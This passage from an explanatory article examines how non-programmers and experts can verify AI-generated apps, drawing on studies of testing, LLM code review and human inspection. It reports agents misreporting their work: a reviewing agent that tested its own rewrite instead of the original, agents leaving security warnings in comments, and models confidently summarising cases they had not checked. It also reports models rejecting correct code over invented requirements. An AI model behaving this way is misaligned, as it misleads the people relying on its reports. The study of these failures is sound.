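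The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Booking the same slot 60 times is closer to one trial than to 60. Sixty varied bookings on one phone on a Sunday evening wouldn't include two patients choosing the same slot in the same second, or an appointment on the day the clocks change. The calculation further assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the physiotherapist would notice only 60% of wrong bookings, the average detection rate in the spreadsheet experiments, the upper limit on the failure rate after 60 apparently clean trials rises from 4.9% to about 8%.

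Finally, testing assumes that the software stays the same, but vibe coding constantly changes it. Waseem and colleagues describe a system of connected services in which regenerating one service replaced its method of checking logins. Other services that depended on it then began to refuse requests. A programmer can see which lines have changed and estimate how much of the earlier testing still counts, but the physiotherapist can't, so the safe course is to start testing again from the beginning after every change, even one that fixes a fault. This is a good reason to group small changes before a round of testing. *Vibe coding for clinicians* recommends saving snapshots of a project at key stages, which would let the physiotherapist go back to a tested version if a new one goes wrong.

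### Rare failures and deliberate ones

For some software, no practical amount of testing can show that it is reliable enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, makes this argument about systems such as aircraft controls, which may need a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years.

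Engineers can fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but reaching the target this way can take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

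Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that anyone can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Modest reliability may be enough for bookings. If one booking in 1,000 went wrong, the practice would have about four mishaps a year, and 3,000 trials without an error could support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli's figures also show that testing becomes much more practical when a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run them quickly. A script could probably make 3,000 bookings in an afternoon, but the test would also need a way to identify the wrong ones.

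This kind of reasoning does not work against attackers. In Butler and Finelli's model, the software's faults are fixed and the inputs arrive by chance. Patients supply fairly ordinary inputs, but an attacker searches for one that makes the software fail and sends it on purpose.

Suppose the database is missing an access rule, and one altered request opens all 400 patients' notes. Suppose also that a patient would send this request by accident once in ten million visits. The failure rate is then one in ten million in ordinary use, but 100% for an attacker who knows the request. The physiotherapist can't judge this risk from thirty thousand clean bookings, because none of them included the altered request. Statistical testing can support the claim that bookings rarely go missing, but not the claim that the notes are private.

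### Tests that need no code

A person without programming knowledge can learn a good deal from a few evenings of planned testing. The easiest method is to write a list of examples with known answers. The physiotherapist should write down the answers before trying the examples, since people are inclined to accept a result once they have seen it. For example, after a first visit at 10:00 on Tuesday, the next free slot might have to be 10:45. The list should also include bookings that the app must refuse. Going through it after every change would catch a lost rule like the one in the workshop scheduler that Vir and colleagues studied.

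The physiotherapist should check what the app has stored as well as what it displays. In the same study, Lovable's scheduler lost the speaker list and the whole schedule when the user reloaded the page. A tester who makes a booking, closes the browser and looks for the booking on another device would catch a fault like that. Working through the list can't reveal problems in cases that nobody thought to write down, and the evidence on omissions suggests that there will be some.

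Vir and colleagues built FlowCheck, a tool that lets users state a rule by clicking on parts of the running app, for example that pressing a certain button must always change a certain total. FlowCheck then searches the code for any way the app could break the rule. Because it does this without running the app, its result doesn't depend on how many cases someone has tried. It found all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four apps, with no false alarms. But such rules could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures that the researchers had earlier found in generated apps, and users still have to think of the rules.

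Running the app beside the old system gives better evidence about everyday use. For four weeks, the practice could keep the paper diary as its official record, enter every booking in both, and compare them each evening. This tests the app on real bookings, using the diary to check whether each one is correct, and a mistake in the app harms nobody as long as staff follow the diary. At 15 appointments a day, this gives 300 trials. If all are correct, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 1%, or about 37 wrong bookings a year.

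Staff have to fill in the diary without using the app. If the receptionist copies bookings from the app, the two will agree even when the app is wrong. Comparing them also doesn't test functions the diary never had, such as text-message reminders and patient logins, and four weeks may not include a bank holiday or a clock change.

Deliberate misuse can reveal faults that normal bookings don't. The physiotherapist can type a date by hand, book an appointment in the past, press the confirm button twice or leave a required box empty. Mancas and Mancas moved one school trip to 2030 and then to the year 1, and the app accepted both dates. The login page needs testing too. Trying a wrong password takes ten seconds and would have exposed the fault in the audited app that let people in without checking their passwords. Opening the app's inner pages without logging in might have revealed the reversed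 login check in the education app that Lovable featured. The physiotherapist should use invented patients for these tests, preferably in a separate copy of the app, because a test that finds a fault can damage or expose real records.

For the most useful privacy test, the physiotherapist creates accounts for two invented patients and adds a treatment note for the first. The physiotherapist opens the note as the first patient, copies its web address, then logs in as the second patient in a different browser and pastes in the address. If the note appears, the app has a serious access fault and should go offline until someone has fixed it. The physiotherapist can repeat the test without logging in, and can also try to change or cancel the first patient's appointment from the second account.

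A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one simple attack failed on one page. The second account still uses the app's own screens, so the result can be clean even if the database has no access rule. Testing for a missing rule means sending an altered request straight to the database, which takes some technical knowledge or help from someone who has it.

Restoring a backup tests whether the practice could recover if the app lost its data. The school-trips app had a button that saved a backup file. It also advertised a backup in the format of Microsoft's database program, but the testers could not get one. Restoring a saved backup was still on their wish list for Google's tool. A user who saw the button might reasonably have assumed that the data was safe.

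The physiotherapist should load a backup into an empty copy of the app, count the patients, and compare a dozen records with the originals, including the longest notes and the most recent bookings. Restoring over the live app could destroy the only good copy of the records. A successful restore shows that this backup works, but not whether the app will make another one next week or whether strangers can download the file.

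## Whether a language model can find the faults in generated code

The physiotherapist has now tested what is visible on the screen, but still can't tell whether a stranger could take the notes straight from the database. Asking a language model to check takes a minute and costs almost nothing. How useful the answer is depends on which model the physiotherapist asks and what information it has.

| Request | What the reviewer works from | What it may add |
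|---|---|---|
| "Is this right?" in the chat that built the app | The code, the request and everything the agent wrote along the way | A second reading |
| The same question in a new chat | The code and whatever the user pastes in | A reading without the agent's earlier reasoning |
| The same question to another company's model | The code and whatever the user pastes in | Different training, so perhaps different blind spots |
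| "Run tests on it" or "try to break in" | What the app actually does | Results that don't depend on a model's opinion |

Suppose the agent built the app on the assumption that any logged-in user may read every note. If the physiotherapist asks for a check in the same chat, the model rereads that assumption and may accept it. A new chat leaves the assumption out, but it also leaves out the original instructions unless the physiotherapist pastes them in. Without those instructions, the model can't check whether the code does what the practice wants. A model from another company may question assumptions that the first model accepts.

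### Asking the same model again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-criticism and revision, and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from changing correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could fix some wrong answers, but it couldn't reliably identify which ones were wrong. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so these percentages are out of date, but the same difficulty could arise whenever a model reviews its work without outside evidence.

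*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several kinds of review on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the 30 items under ten conditions, in 900 sessions altogether.

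Song scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines recall, the share of the real faults that a reviewer finds, with precision, the share of reported faults that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the booking app has five faults, and a reviewer reports ten, of which three are real. Precision is 30%, recall is 60% and F1 is 40%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything or by reporting only the one fault it is sure of.

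Claude's F1 was 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% when it did so in a new session. The difference could be chance, and it doesn't isolate the effect of starting afresh, because the new sessions also lacked the original request. Song also tested a second review in the same conversation, telling the model after its first review that it might have missed something and should check again from the beginning. F1 for the second review was 21.7%, and this was the only condition that did significantly worse than a review in a new session. Most people would probably type something similar, such as "Are you sure? Look again", and it seems to be a poor way to ask for a review.

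The low overall scores are a poor measure of how reliable AI review is. A program matched findings to planted errors by line numbers and keywords, and it counted a genuine fault that nobody had planted as a false alarm. Many of Claude's reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean, so the program may have failed to credit some correct findings.

### Asking a different model

In Song's best-known result, one review by Claude in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the gap of about four percentage points was not significant. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair combined models from different companies.

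The two headline figures are also from the top of their ranges. Across repeated runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Adding a review by a third model to the best mixed pair raised the share found only to 58%. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and on those a new Claude session had the highest F1 score, 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. The reviewing models date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since replaced them.

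The models missed most errors of omission, a weakness that would matter a great deal for the booking app. Each item lacked one thing it should have included. Claude in a new session found 19% of these omissions and GPT-5.4 found 21%, compared with about half of the factual errors. The marketing professionals who judged data analyses also had trouble noticing omissions.

A reviewer that also rewrites the code can make it worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 programming-contest problems. A model then reviewed each draft without running it and submitted either the original program or a revised one. The table shows how many of the submitted programs passed hidden tests.

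| Who wrote the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts helped a lot, but the result was no better than Claude's unreviewed work and cost about twice as much. For these two models, it made more sense to have the stronger one write the program than correct the weaker one's draft. However, contest problems come with exact instructions, whereas most of what could go wrong in the booking app involves requirements the physiotherapist never wrote down.

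### What a second checker adds

A second review is worth less if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Let p be the chance that a reviewer misses a given fault, and suppose it is the same for both. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's score then has a variance of p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − p². The correlation between them, ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance:

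ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging this gives the chance that a fault gets past both:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 40% of faults and their misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and 16% of faults get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. If ρ is 1, the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first, and 40% get past both.

Song's counts allow a rough estimate of ρ. The Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common, so both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. Allowing for their slightly different miss rates, this gives a correlation of about 0.3. Some of that correlation must come from errors that are hard for any reviewer to see, and choosing a second model that differs more from the first would not remove that part.

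The formula also shows how far a clean report can be trusted. In the audit of 200 live vibe-coded apps, 64% had an access fault. Suppose the booking app has the same 64% chance of an access fault, and the model misses such a fault 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

| Reviews that found nothing | Chance that the app still has an access fault |
|---|---|
| None yet | 64% |
| One model | 42% |
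| Two models, ρ = 0.5 | 33% |
| Two models, ρ = 0 | 22% |

The 40% is invented, and a good current model may do much better. But the physiotherapist doesn't know the true figure for an app like this, and a clean report feels far more reassuring than a fall from 64% to 42%.

There are good reasons to expect a positive ρ. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers reading ambiguous instructions in the same way and choosing similar designs. Language models can also do both.

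In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

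The 60% comes from older models answering exam questions, so it can't be applied to code review. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, since strong models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. Still, the finding about accuracy suggests that better models may not make second opinions more valuable, because although they miss less, they may increasingly miss the same things.

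### Models that reject correct code

A model reviewing code can also report faults that aren't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if short programs met their written requirements, and found that the models rejected many correct programs. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one well-known collection when asked only for a yes or no, and over 70% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. In nearly half of all false rejections, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example that would show it. In another 14%, it rejected the code for breaking a requirement that nobody had stated.

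In a later replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found that many of the programs treated as correct were not. The test code for the largest collection defined its checks but never ran them, and each reference program in it was counted about six times on average. Farrag repeated the study in November with six late-2026 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and then investigated the disputed programs.

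| | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected, March study (average) | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs rejected, November models, same scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Correct programs rejected, November models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Faulty programs accepted, November models, corrected labels | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Better models probably explain much of the fall between the first two rows, but Farrag also changed other parts of the set-up and can't separate the causes. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because the search for mislabelled programs focused on those the models had rejected.

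This is the best evidence that current models can find faults by reading code. They accepted only about one faulty program in 100. When they correctly rejected a program and explained why, the explanation identified the planted fault 99.5% of the time, as judged by other models, and the proposed fix passed the tests in 93% of cases. They also caught mistakes that the makers of the collections had overlooked. Farrag confirmed faults in 79 programs that had passed the first audit of the labels. A reviewing model had already named the fault in 29 of the 39 programs confirmed in one round of checks. Many of the confirmed faults appear only with extreme numbers.

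Song's reviewers found barely half of the errors, while Farrag's found nearly all. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks also differed. Farrag's reviewers each had one short function and a written statement of what it should do, whereas Song's had longer pieces of work and were asked to find whatever was wrong. The booking app is thousands of lines long, and its requirements are a few chat messages, so reviewing it is likely to be much harder than Farrag's task.

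Even a low rate of false rejection can fill a report with false alarms if most of the code is correct. Suppose 10 of 100 functions are faulty. At Farrag's rates for explained reviews, a model would flag 9.9 of the faulty functions and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so 35% of its alarms would be false. If 30 of the functions are faulty, the share falls to 12%. If only one is faulty, the share rises to about 85%. A physiotherapist who fixes the faults and asks for another review can therefore expect a larger share of the new list to be wrong, even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed.

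Requiring several reviewers to approve every change, as Monperrus recommends, catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. If two reviewers each rejected 5.9% of correct functions, independently of each other, at least one of them would reject about 11%. Monperrus also recommends that reviewing models flag code they can't assess. That would help the physiotherapist, who needs to know which parts of the app the model couldn't check.

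### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Coding agents often finish by writing tests and reporting that they all pass. Suppose the physiotherapist asks that patients be able to cancel "up to a day before" an appointment, meaning 24 hours. The agent takes this to mean any time on the previous calendar day, so a patient can cancel a 9 a.m. appointment at 11 p.m. the night before. When the agent writes a test, it still has the same reading of the request and its own code in its context, so it checks that the app accepts the 11 p.m. cancellation and reports a pass.

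Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often tests written by a model catch faults in generated code. They had five models write programs for standard tasks and kept the faulty programs whose faults were hardest to notice. In one set-up, the model wrote tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code. In the other, it wrote them in a new conversation from the request alone. Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the request alone caught 25%.

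Seeing the code seems to make a model's tests worse. When the researchers gave a model both the request and the code in a new conversation, its tests were only about two percentage points better than when it had the code alone. Telling it to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap. The likely reason, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), is that a model shown faulty code can mistake the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models shown faulty code wrote more tests that confirmed the fault (3.84% of their tests) than tests that exposed it (2.98%).

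The number of tests was a poor guide to their quality. One method nearly doubled the number that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote but caught fewer faults than tests written from the request. The share of the code that the tests ran was also a poor guide. Tests written after the code and tests written from the request both ran more than 95% of its lines on average, and both missed most of the faults. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it expects the faulty result.

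Konstantinou and colleagues used fairly small models and deliberately picked difficult faults, so a strong current model would probably catch more than 25%. Their result supports the objection that a builder who also writes the tests is marking its own work. It also suggests that the physiotherapist could get better tests by opening a new chat, pasting in the request without the code, and asking for a list of test cases in plain language, each with the answer the app should give, such as "cancel at 11 p.m. for 9 a.m. the next day: allowed". The new chat may well misread the request in the same way, but the physiotherapist will see the mistake at once, because checking the answers requires knowledge of the practice, not of code.

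### Having a model attack the app

A model that can run the app can try the privacy test that the physiotherapist couldn't do, using a script that logs in as one invented patient and requests another's notes directly from the database. The script has to run against a copy with the same database settings as the live app, because the rules that protect the notes may be in those settings rather than in the code. A reviewer who reads only the code could fail to notice that the database lacks a rule, or could report a missing check that the database already makes.

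The agents' fault reports in the audit of 200 live apps were useful, but only after the researchers had cut them from 11,150 to 1,186 confirmed faults. A list taken straight from a model has not been filtered in this way.

What the agent runs also matters. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, the same kind of review task with permission to run code. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that. Those tests could show that the correction worked, but not that the original was faulty. By the uncorrected labels, the agent rejected 18% of the correct programs, more than the average for the models that couldn't run code.

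Someone who reads only that an agent "ran the code and all tests passed" could easily assume it tested the app they have. An agent can leave out other important information, or put it where the physiotherapist would never look, as some agents did with security warnings they left in code comments. Robert Martin's advice to read the part of an agent's report about what it had not done is sound if the report has such a part. The physiotherapist can ask the agent to report which checks it ran, on which version of the app, which ones failed or couldn't run, and which known risks remain.

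### What to do with a list of possible faults

Suppose a new chat returns twelve findings, and the physiotherapist knows that perhaps a third are false alarms but not which. It helps to have asked for explanations. They add about two false alarms per 100 functions in Farrag's estimate, but someone who can't read code can't check a bare verdict. For each finding, the physiotherapist can ask the model which of the practice's rules the fault breaks and what exact steps would make it appear on the screen. Jin and Chen similarly suggest making reviewers cite the requirement and give a concrete example.

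The physiotherapist can then settle many findings without any programming. If one finding is that patients can book more than one appointment a week, the physiotherapist knows this is intended and can cross it off as an invented requirement. If another is that pressing the confirm button twice creates two bookings, the physiotherapist can try it in a test copy of the app. A fault that appears as described is real. One that doesn't appear may still be real, since the steps could be slightly wrong, but it can go lower on the list unless it concerns privacy.

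Models' severity labels don't help much in deciding which findings to check first. In Song's experiment, models from other companies labelled 70% of the real errors they found as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. The physiotherapist should instead sort the findings by what would happen if each were true, so that a claim that strangers can read the notes comes before a claim that the calendar is slow.

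Asking a model again is a weak way to identify false alarms. Farrag had second reviews for 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and the models withdrew only 28. Some of those programs were in fact faulty, so the models were right to reject them, but a false alarm can evidently survive a second review. A new chat may also miss a real fault that an earlier one found. The physiotherapist learns more by running the steps than by counting how many chats agree.

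Pasting in the whole list of reported faults and telling the agent to fix everything is risky, because the agent will then change code that was working. When Farrag's models proposed fixes for programs that had no faults, 29% of the fixes failed the tests or didn't run. It is safer to save a snapshot, have the agent fix one confirmed fault, repeat the steps that exposed it, and then check the list of bookings with known answers. If something else breaks, the physiotherapist will know which change was responsible.

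The physiotherapist won't be able to confirm or dismiss some findings, and these are likely to include the most serious ones. A finding such as "The notes table has no row-level rule" has no steps to try on the screen. A model can attempt the attack on a copy of the app, and if it succeeds, the live app should go offline. If the attack fails or the model can't run it, the finding is still open. The physiotherapist should then treat it as true until someone who can read the database settings has looked at them, because an unnecessary week of phone bookings would be a nuisance, while a real leak would expose 400 patients. The reviewer will have a specific question to answer, which takes much less time than reviewing the whole app.

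## How expert verification works, and whether experts can keep up

The agent that built the booking app had to produce one program that would satisfy the physiotherapist, and thousands of different programs would have done. An engineer who inspects the app's database settings has to look for ways this particular program could fail. If one altered request returns a patient's notes, the app is unsafe. Even if the app refuses every request the engineer tries, that doesn't prove it is safe, because privacy depends on how it handles every request that anyone might send.

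Checking work is sometimes much easier than producing it. Sorting 400 names alphabetically by comparing them two at a time can take about 2,900 comparisons, even with the best possible method. Checking that the list is in order takes 399, one for each neighbouring pair. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a couple of minutes by making sure each row, column and box contains every digit once.

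Both checks work because somebody has stated exactly what a right answer is. If the only rule for the list is that the names must be in order, a program that deletes 399 names and prints the last one will pass. The rule must also require every name to be there. Each check also covers only one list or one puzzle. To show that a program will sort every list correctly, an engineer has to reason about how it works, since nobody can try every list.

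Parts of the booking app are easy to check, like the sorted list. The engineer can look for double bookings in a day of 15 appointments by sorting them by start time and making sure that none starts before the previous one ends. Security is harder to check, partly because nobody has written down everything the app must refuse to do, and partly because two parts that work well separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the booking form accepts any text as a patient's name, and the calendar displays names as people typed them. An attacker can type a small program instead of a name. When the physiotherapist opens the calendar, the browser runs that program with the physiotherapist's access to the notes. An engineer who reads only the form or only the calendar may see nothing wrong. An app with 20 features has 190 pairs of features that might interact, and a 21st feature adds 20 more.

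Generated code is in some ways harder to review than a colleague's. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues point out in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) that agents tend to change more files at once, and that models present risky and routine code with the same confidence. A reviewer can ask either a colleague or a model why the code was written that way, but the model's reason may be invented afterwards. In a workshop with 17 practitioners, trust problems received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". The group was small, but all its members had reviewed this kind of code.

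### An engineer goes through the booking app

Suppose the physiotherapist hires an engineer to check the app. The engineer first asks what the app must protect. Treatment notes and phone numbers obviously need protection, but appointment times may also be sensitive, since they show that somebody needs treatment. The engineer then lists five kinds of visitor: a stranger, a patient looking at their own records, a patient looking at someone else's, the receptionist and the physiotherapist. Each might try to create, read, change or delete a note, a phone number or an appointment, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 yes-or-no questions. The physiotherapist can answer all of them, including whether the receptionist may read the notes, but would probably not have thought to ask most of them.

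Next, the engineer follows one note through the app. The physiotherapist types it into a form, the browser sends it over the internet, and the database stores it in a row with the patient's number. The engineer then looks for other places the note ends up. The app may copy it into an error log or a nightly backup, or send it to an outside AI service if it has a button that summarises notes. Each copy needs its own protection, and the physiotherapist needs the engineer to find them.

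The engineer then looks for where the app decides who may read the note. This check has to be on the server or in the database's row-level rules, because a stranger can bypass the page. The engineer also searches for other routes to the notes, such as a search box, an export button or an old version of the page that is still online. A single unprotected route is enough to expose all the notes. Finding these routes takes knowledge of how web applications work, so the physiotherapist would be unlikely to find them by looking at the screen.

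After that, the engineer tries to break into a copy of the app that contains only invented patients. For every question the physiotherapist answered "no", the engineer sends a request that the app should refuse. The engineer also books one slot twice at the same moment and types a small program into the name box. These attacks bypass the app's screens, which the physiotherapist used for their own privacy test.

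The engineer also checks who maintains the packages the app depends on and whether those packages have known vulnerabilities, and searches the code and its earlier versions for passwords. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. One set up projects by hand because Claude sometimes chose package versions that were out of date or did not exist. Others handled the login system and the database design themselves. The developers also described faults that a working demonstration had not revealed, including a fix that had silently switched off the checks on what users typed.

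The physiotherapist has already tried restoring a backup. The engineer asks whether an intruder who got into the app could also delete the backups, and whether any log would show which notes the intruder had read. Without such a log, the physiotherapist would have to assume that all 400 patients were affected by a break-in.

The engineer will also have questions for the physiotherapist. For example, the code may let patients cancel until midnight the day before, but the engineer can't tell from the code whether that suits the practice.

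### How much reviewers find

The most impressive results come from inspection, a slow and expensive method. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how teams of about four people inspected programs at IBM. They studied the material beforehand, then met, and one of them talked through every piece of logic while the others looked for errors. A moderator recorded each error and kept the team from trying to solve it on the spot. Meetings lasted no more than two hours, because people find fewer errors when they are tired. If more than 5% of the material needed rework, the team inspected all of it again.

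At the insurance company Aetna, teams used this method on a business program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another eight per thousand. No more turned up in the acceptance test or the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. About half of the errors they caught were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. That is encouraging, because spreadsheet inspectors and language models are both bad at noticing omissions. But the inspectors had a written design to compare the code with and checklists of what programmers often leave out, while the physiotherapist's engineer has only a few chat messages. The 82% figure also comes from a single program and excludes errors that nobody noticed.

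Everyday code review, in which a colleague or two comment on the changed lines, is much lighter. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. This evidence does not support the paper's title. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the 15% figure does not measure how many of the defects reviewers find. If three of a reviewer's 20 comments identify defects, the share is 15% whether the code had three defects or thirty.

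The same objection limits what anyone can conclude from *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius), which classified 759 defects from 32 reviews. About 75% had no effect on what the software visibly did, and fixing them mainly made the code easier to understand and change. That benefits a team that will work on the code for years more than a physiotherapist who will never read it, though it may help the coding agent that adds the next feature.

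Reviewers do better with code they know. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of it, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time reviewing it. Comments also became less useful once a change involved 20 or more files. An engineer seeing the whole booking app for the first time has both disadvantages.

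Reading speed matters too. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, analysed by the firm that made the review software. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at a time, and the firm set a maximum of 400. It advised them to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all.

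Reviewers at Cisco also found hardly any defects in changes that the author had annotated for them. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made the reviewers less critical. After looking through 300 of these reviews, the firm favoured the first explanation. Less critical reviewing is a more serious worry with generated code, because a model can produce a reassuring explanation without having checked anything. One developer told Latif and colleagues about approving a change after only a skim, because the model had supplied a tidy, confident summary of the unusual cases it claimed to handle.

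### What developers do with generated code

In 2025 many experienced developers kept agents under close control. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna et al., 2025) observed 13 of them at work and surveyed 99 more. Nine of the 13 were working in their own field and reviewed every change the agent made. The 13 typically gave their agents only one or two steps per request, even when the full plan had 70.

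Three of the developers were working on unfamiliar tasks, and they behaved a little more like the physiotherapist. They did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output with suspicion, and two of them refused to let it install some packages. Their general engineering experience evidently helped even where they lacked specific knowledge. All eight survey respondents who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work thought agents unsuitable for it. Huang and colleagues recruited respondents from people active in AI projects on GitHub, so hostility to AI is unlikely to explain this view. But agents have improved greatly since then, and some experts have loosened their control.

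A year later, Latif and colleagues found less careful habits among 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and the remaining 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. Almost all (99.1%) had at some point accepted generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

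The 99.1% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who has accepted a subtle bug even once. If one in every 100 accepted changes has a subtle bug, 99.3% of developers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) will have accepted at least one by their 500th change. The 93.1% figure is harder to dismiss, because a developer who can't explain a solution is in much the same position as the physiotherapist.

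Developers who read code more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often, with a correlation of −0.53, which is fairly strong for a survey. Both measures were self-reported, so some of the correlation may reflect how conscientious developers are in general, or think they are. About half of developers with eight or more years' experience said they read every line thoroughly, compared with about one in ten of those with less.

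Latif and colleagues also tested understanding directly, by having each of the 14 developers they observed explain, fix or change something in an app partway through building it. Those who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it. Two developers who had typed almost nothing were just as quick, because their teams' standing instructions had made the agent arrange the code in a way they already knew. This suggests a way to make expert checking faster. If an app-building platform arranged every app in the same way, an engineer who had checked fifty of them would know where to look in the next.

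### Reading 2,000 lines a day

Willison asks what else breaks when a programmer goes from producing 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. Code review is an obvious candidate. The table shows how long it takes to read a day's code once at three reading speeds.

| Reading speed | 200 lines | 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 539 lines an hour (Fagan, Aetna's business program) | 22 minutes | 3 hours 43 minutes |
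| 400 lines an hour (AgileConnection, Cisco) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 150 lines an hour (Fagan, operating-system code) | 1 hour 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |

Even at 400 lines an hour, reviewing the 2,000 lines one programmer produces in a day would take five hours, split into at least four sittings if nobody reads for more than 90 minutes at a time. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that developers spent about six hours a week on review, which at the same speed covers 2,400 lines, or little more than one day's output. Fagan's speeds are for a meeting of several people and exclude their preparation time. For operating-system code, he estimated that the whole process, including corrections, takes 90 to 100 person-hours per thousand lines. At that rate, inspecting 2,000 lines would occupy about 24 people for a full working day.

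Some projects have far exceeded the pace in Willison's 2,000-line illustration, though much generated code is routine. Willison (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner had agents rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different language. The rewrite took 11 days and added over a million lines. Reading them once at 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner relied on reviews by models and on Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million checks. He corrected the agents' process instead of fixing the code by hand. When Willison wrote about the rewrite, Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the new version for nearly a month, and hardly anyone had noticed.

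Sumner didn't need to read the code largely because the existing tests already defined what Bun should do. That made the rewrite more like the sorted list than the booking app, which has no earlier version and no independent tests.

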